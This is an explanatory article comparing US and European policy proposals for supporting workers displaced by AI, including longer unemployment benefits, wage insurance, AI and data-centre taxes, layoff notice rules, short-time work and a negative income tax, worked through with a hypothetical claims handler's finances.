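Nearly 80% of Americans polled in October 2026 said it was extremely or very important to protect workers in the age of AI. Politicians, researchers and AI companies have published many plans for doing so. The plans differ on who should qualify, who should pay, and how bad the job market must get before extra help begins. The federal bills described here had not become law as of autumn 2026. Any that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

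### Longer unemployment benefits

Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, wants to rebuild the ordinary unemployment system. On 23 October 2026, he and three other Democrats announced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). The bill would set federal minimum standards for benefits, which now vary widely by state, and cover more kinds of workers. Benefits could last 52 weeks, rather than the usual maximum of 26, when unemployment reached 8.5%. Gig workers and others outside the system could claim a separate "jobseeker's allowance".

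People who lost their jobs to technological change could also receive Transition Wages for up to 26 more weeks while they retrained. According to another news report Blake cites, income support during retraining could last up to two years, and the bill would test tuition grants. Democrats lack a Senate majority, so the bill will probably fail unless some Republicans support it.

Suppose a claims handler earning $60,000 a year loses her job to an AI system, and her state pays $500 a week in unemployment benefits. She receives $13,000 over the first 26 weeks, and would get another $13,000 during a 26-week course if Transition Wages paid the same rate. She then takes a job at $48,000 a year. Over the five years after losing her job, she earns $192,000 instead of the $300,000 she would have earned at her old pay, and the $26,000 in benefits covers about a quarter of the difference. Wage insurance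 that paid half the gap between her old and new pay for two years, up to a total of $10,000, would raise that share to a third.

National unemployment has reached the 8.5% threshold in only four periods since the late 1940s: 1975, the early 1980s, the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. The rate was 4.0% in November 2026, and about 7.7 million more people would have to be out of work for it to reach 8.5% again. AI could seriously harm a few occupations long before that, although Transition Wages might help some of the workers affected.

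People who give up looking for work do not count as unemployed. A trigger based on official unemployment would therefore do little for places like Britain's former coalfields, where much of the unemployment is hidden.

The AI company Anthropic also ties its proposals to the unemployment rate. In its 5% scenario, the company's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends training grants, wage insurance, easier occupational licensing rules and wider access to investment accounts. It treats high unemployment as the strongest single sign that the gains from AI are not reaching people, but also advises governments to watch wages, underemployment and the share of people in the labour force. A trigger that combined several of these measures would be more reliable than one based on unemployment alone.

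Third Way, a centre-left American think tank, proposes expanding support automatically when layoffs spike. Layoff figures should rise sooner than the unemployment rate, which matters if job losses are sudden. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90% of automation-related job losses come in the first year of recessions. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms were hiring young workers less often without dismissing more of them, and a layoff trigger would miss that decline in hiring.

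### Insurance for a mild shock, cash for a severe one

Several plans include wage insurance. The American scheme for workers over 50 got people back into work sooner and more than paid for itself. Third Way wants a federal version for workers in the middle or late in their careers. The economist Robert Litan has promoted the idea for years. In *Wage insurance*, Litan (2016) presented it as something both parties might accept. He returned to the subject of displaced workers in autumn 2026, and in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* he offers it as a new way to protect workers from disruption caused by AI.

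*Resilient by Design* (Marinescu, 2025) proposes two programmes because nobody knows how bad the disruption from AI will be. If AI raises unemployment only briefly, people mainly need insurance against lost income and help moving to new industries. If it leaves a large part of the population permanently without work, they need a guaranteed income, and there is less point in pushing them to look for jobs.

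AI Adjustment Insurance would give workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance for a limited time. The Digital Dividend would pay everyone a small cash benefit, financed by a tax on the digital sector. If jobs became scarce across the economy, the government could raise the dividend.

The Digital Dividend would reach people whom the insurance cannot, including graduates who never get a first job and workers who cannot prove that they lost their old one to AI. Paying $1,000 a year to each of about 270 million American adults would cost $270 billion a year, but each payment would replace less than 2% of the claims handler's old salary. The government would have to increase the dividend many times over for it to matter much to her.

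Even a small dividend would give the government a list of recipients and a way of paying them, so it could raise the amount within weeks in an emergency. Trade Adjustment Assistance often took months or years to reach the workers it approved. But because every voter would receive the dividend, the government might find it hard to limit increases to emergencies.

### Making AI companies pay

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act on 24 September 2026. The bill would help workers and families through a federal trust fund paid for by the large AI companies expected to profit most. The economist Heather Boushey describes it in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Supporting Workers in an AI World*, and notes that the value of AI-linked firms has risen by $27 trillion in three years.

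The bill builds on a plan Senator Mark Kelly published in 2025, which proposed an AI Horizon Fund, financed by leading AI companies, to help with jobs and electricity costs. His office warned in *Kelly Releases AI for America* that there could be 12 million job transitions by 2030 and that data centres might use up to 12% of the country's electricity by then.

If the government spent $27,000 on each of 12 million workers, as Trade Adjustment Assistance did on each participant, the total would be $324 billion. That is about 1% of the $27 trillion rise in share prices, but such a rise is not income, and a highly valued company can still be losing money. The cost could be much lower, because many of the 12 million would change jobs by choice or need little help.

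Other proposals would tax data centres or AI use. Wyden would impose an excise tax on data-centre operators and end several of their tax breaks, including certain research credits and faster write-offs for equipment. Fortune (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has suggested taxing AI companies partly on the energy their data centres use. It also reports on a bill to tax AI tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes. AI companies often charge by the number of tokens used.

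Each of these taxes would raise money, but none would apply only to AI that replaces workers. An insurer would pay the same token tax on a system that helps its claims staff as on one that takes over their work. Businesses might also avoid a tax on token sales by running a free model on their own computers. The rate would also need constant review as token prices change. A tax of $1 per million tokens adds 10% to a price of $10, but doubles the cost if the price falls to $1.

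An ideal automation tax would apply to each task a machine takes over from a worker, as in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, but tax offices could not easily count such tasks. Data centres and energy use are easier to measure, and taxing them is a reasonable way to pay for benefits but a poor way to slow job losses. Ending tax breaks on equipment has the advantage that the government would stop paying part of its cost.

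The most far-reaching proposal is Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. According to Fortune, it would impose a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and give the public shares in the companies. The shares should gain value if AI replaces many workers and its makers profit, which is when people would need the money most. They would be worth much less if competition cut AI prices and the profits went to the firms using AI. The threat of more such taxes could also deter investors.

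Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that giving workers a stake in their employers somewhat reduces excessive automation. Sanders's fund would probably not have the same effect, because public ownership of shares in OpenAI does not change what an insurer would gain or lose by replacing its claims staff.

### Would more support keep people out of work?

Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator, and Michael Solon of the Hudson Institute oppose the whole approach. In *Government Won’t Help the AI Job Transition*, they argue that earlier programmes "have done little to benefit those making the transition" and raised costs for everyone else. In their view, new technology makes a country richer by freeing workers and money for better uses, so the gain is greatest when both move quickly. They fear that larger safety nets could leave millions idle.

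Some past programmes have had failures. The official evaluation of Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme, estimated a net loss to society, and Germany's bridge payments gave miners little reason to look for work. But Hyman's stronger study found that the same American programme raised workers' earnings for most of a decade. Wage insurance encouraged people to work, since it pays only those who take a job.

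Longer unemployment benefits are harder to judge. They can make people search longer for work, although the comparison of neighbouring American counties after 2008 found no sign that they reduced employment. Marinescu also reads the research as showing that generous support has only limited effects on work. The objection to longer searches also depends on displaced workers otherwise moving quickly into better jobs, which few of the coal miners or factory workers in the American records did.

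Some supporters of the safety net share part of Solon and Gramm's scepticism about new programmes. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* warns that many proposals are too specific to work, and recommends ordinary unemployment insurance because it exists in all 50 states and can respond to any shock. Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* also calls for stronger support for people who lose a job for any reason. Neither approach would require officials to decide whether AI caused a layoff, whereas Transition Wages and Marinescu's insurance would.

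But since the Great Recession, many states have reduced unemployment benefits, shortened how long they last and restricted who can get them, according to NELP's *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss*. NELP, an advocacy group for workers, also estimates that each dollar of benefits produces nearly two dollars of local economic activity. The effect is probably smaller when unemployment is low and businesses are already busy.

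Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* cites a 2022 Bureau of Labor Statistics finding that almost 75% of unemployed people who might have been eligible for unemployment insurance had not applied for it. The rules confused some of them, and the complicated application discouraged others. Extra weeks of benefits would not help these people. Simpler forms, or automatic enrolment when an employer reports a layoff, might help more people for less money.

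In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes that unions run unemployment benefits and retraining. Unions would help displaced workers apply, and would meet people they rarely have contact with. Unions already help run unemployment funds in Sweden and Denmark. In the United States, however, union membership is at a historic low, so many unions would need staff and offices in places where they have neither. Republicans who oppose higher benefits would be even less likely to vote for a plan designed to strengthen unions.

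### Telling workers sooner

A worker who knows her job will end can save, look for work or start a course while she is still being paid. Federal law already requires most American employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. New York requires 90 days and covers smaller firms. In March 2025 the state also began using its notice form to ask employers whether automation was a reason for the layoffs.

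Almost no employer answered yes in the first year, even though companies across the country were publicly blaming AI for tens of thousands of job cuts. Managers may have been unsure of the cause, or may have seen no benefit in putting it on an official form. Fortune describes a similar federal proposal to have employers disclose AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. If officials used employers' answers to decide who got extra help, workers' eligibility would depend on how their former employers described the layoffs.

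The notice itself is more useful than the question about AI. In *Mandatory Notice of Layoff, Job Search, and Efficiency* (2025), Cederlöf, Fredriksson, Nekoei and Seim compared Swedish workers just above and just below 55, the age at which they became entitled to longer notice. Hyman and colleagues studied wage insurance in a similar way. Longer notice reduced workers' losses, partly because they could search while still employed. This comparison is much better evidence than the raw American survey figures on written notice.

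The Swedish workers were older and mostly had long service, so younger people might gain less from notice. Workers who know they are leaving may also produce less, and notice helps only if there are jobs to find.

Under European Union law, an employer planning collective redundancies must first consult workers' representatives about ways to avoid them or reduce the harm, and must notify a public authority. The dismissals normally cannot take effect until 30 days after that notification. These rules apply whatever the reason for the cuts, so nobody needs to prove that AI caused them.

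France also gives workers a limited right to retraining. Under its labour code, an employer may dismiss a worker because of technological change only after making every effort to train and adapt her, and only if it cannot place her in another suitable job in the company or the French part of its group. A bank that automates its accounts department would have to consider the clerks for vacancies elsewhere in the bank before dismissing them. The duty resembles the guarantee in Limburg's mines, except that the Dutch companies also had to look for jobs with other employers.

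Such rules help most in a large company that is still hiring. They can do little for the staff of a small translation agency that loses all its customers. They might also make employers more cautious about hiring, which would be unfortunate if AI is already making it harder for young people to find a first job.

### Limits on replacing people

Some American states have restricted automation directly. A 2024 New York law requires state agencies to report on their use of automated decision systems and protects state employees from losing hours or duties because of AI. Illinois passed a law in 2025 that bars community colleges from using AI in place of a qualified instructor to teach a course.

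Both laws cover public services, where the government either employs the workers or provides much of the funding. A state that imposed the same rule on private insurers might lose the work to another state. As on the docks, the laws mainly benefit people who already have the jobs. A public agency can still shrink by leaving posts empty when people retire, which protects current staff but leaves fewer openings for new workers.

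The case for these limits is stronger for work that people want a human to do for reasons other than protecting jobs, such as checking a benefit decision or teaching a class. Where AI does the work just as well, taxpayers pay for the delay every year, and the limits have the same weakness as Germany's coal subsidies. It would usually be cheaper to adopt the technology and guarantee the existing staff another job or an early pension.

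### Sharing out the remaining hours

Under short-time work, a firm cuts its employees' hours instead of dismissing some of them, and the government replaces part of the lost pay. In Germany, the usual rate is 60% of lost take-home pay, or 67% for parents. If halving an employee's hours cut her take-home pay from €2,000 to €1,000 a month, she would receive €600 at the 60% rate, for a total of €1,600. She would also keep her job, and the firm would not have to find and train a replacement when orders recovered.

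Whether short-time work saves jobs depends on how long a firm's trouble lasts and how severe it is. Cahuc, Kramarz and Nevoux (2021), in *The Heterogeneous Impact of Short-Time Work*, studied the French scheme during the Great Recession. It saved jobs in firms whose revenue had dropped sharply. In firms with milder problems, it reduced hours without saving jobs, so the government was paying for jobs that would have survived anyway.

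*Subsidizing Labour Hoarding in Recessions* (Giupponi and Landais, 2023) gives more reason to doubt that subsidizing reduced hours works well in long-lasting shocks. It compares Italian firms that were eligible for the subsidy with similar firms that were excluded because of their size or industry. Firms that used the subsidy cut hours substantially and kept many more people on their payrolls. But less productive firms were especially likely to use it, so it gave their workers little long-run protection. When the downturn persisted, the subsidy also kept workers from moving to more productive firms.

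This suggests that short-time work would mostly postpone dismissal for someone whose tasks AI has taken over for good, because her employer still wouldn't need her when the subsidy ended. It could still help in a recession if it stopped many firms from laying off staff at once, since a worker dismissed a year later might face a better job market. The two studies did not cover AI, so the size of that benefit is a guess.

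Germany's ordinary scheme is meant for temporary losses of work. Under a different version for permanent losses, workers can move to a "transfer company" for up to a year, where they receive a similar allowance while they look for a new job or train for one. This is a better model for AI because it spreads out the arrival of jobseekers without subsidising work that nobody needs.

### If jobs stay scarce

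Most of these tools depend on a displaced worker being able to find another job eventually. In *Economic Policy for AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that would match people across a wide range of mental work), an essay for Google DeepMind's policy institute, Jacobs and Imas (2026) therefore consider whether each of eleven policies would remain useful in different scenarios. They also consider how each policy would affect people's welfare and their say in society, and whether a government could carry it out.

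The table applies the durability test to the main proposals in this section, based on how each one works.

| Tool | If most people soon find work | If jobs stay scarce for years |
|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | Makes up part of the drop in pay | Pays nothing to people who find no job |
| Retraining | Helps where employers have vacancies | Trainees compete for too few jobs |
| Longer unemployment benefits | Cover the search for work | Run out while people are still unemployed |
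| Advance notice | Lets people search sooner | Gives time to save, but little else |
| Short-time work | Keeps people employed through a slump | Postpones dismissal |
| Digital Dividend | Adds a little income | Helps only if the government raises it greatly |

Of these proposals, wage insurance has the best record in ordinary times, but it would not help people who never worked again. Its low cost also depends on workers finding new jobs. If wages shrank as a share of the economy, so would funding for unemployment insurance, because American states finance it mainly through taxes on employers' payrolls.

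A related Google DeepMind paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, compares 24 policies in situations ranging from mild disruption to an economy with almost no human labour. It recommends starting with a negative income tax, supported by help for particular industries. Its ranking of the policies comes from an evaluation by several software agents, so it is closer to organised opinion than to evidence from trials.

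A negative income tax pays people whose earnings fall below a certain level. In its simplest form, the payment is

*G* − *t* × earnings

where *G* is the amount a person with no earnings receives and *t* is the rate at which the payment falls as she earns more. Suppose *G* is $15,000 and *t* is 30%. The claims handler would get $15,000 a year while she had no work, $9,000 if she earned $20,000, and only $600 in a job paying $48,000. Above $50,000 she would get nothing.

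A negative income tax would support the claims handler for as long as she needed it, and officials would not have to ask why she had lost her job. It would also cover a graduate who had never had a job. But it is weak insurance against an ordinary layoff. The claims handler earns $12,000 a year less in her new job, and $600 would replace little of that. American trials between 1968 and 1982 found that people who received a negative income tax worked somewhat less, though that would matter less if there were few jobs to take.

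With these figures, every additional 10 million people without earnings would cost the government $150 billion a year, plus the taxes they used to pay. Whether it could afford that depends on how much richer AI made everyone else and how well the government could tax the gains. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) examines scenarios that combine faster growth, greater inequality and job losses with a larger share of income going to owners of capital. If that share grew, a government that relied on taxing wages would have to find much of the money elsewhere.
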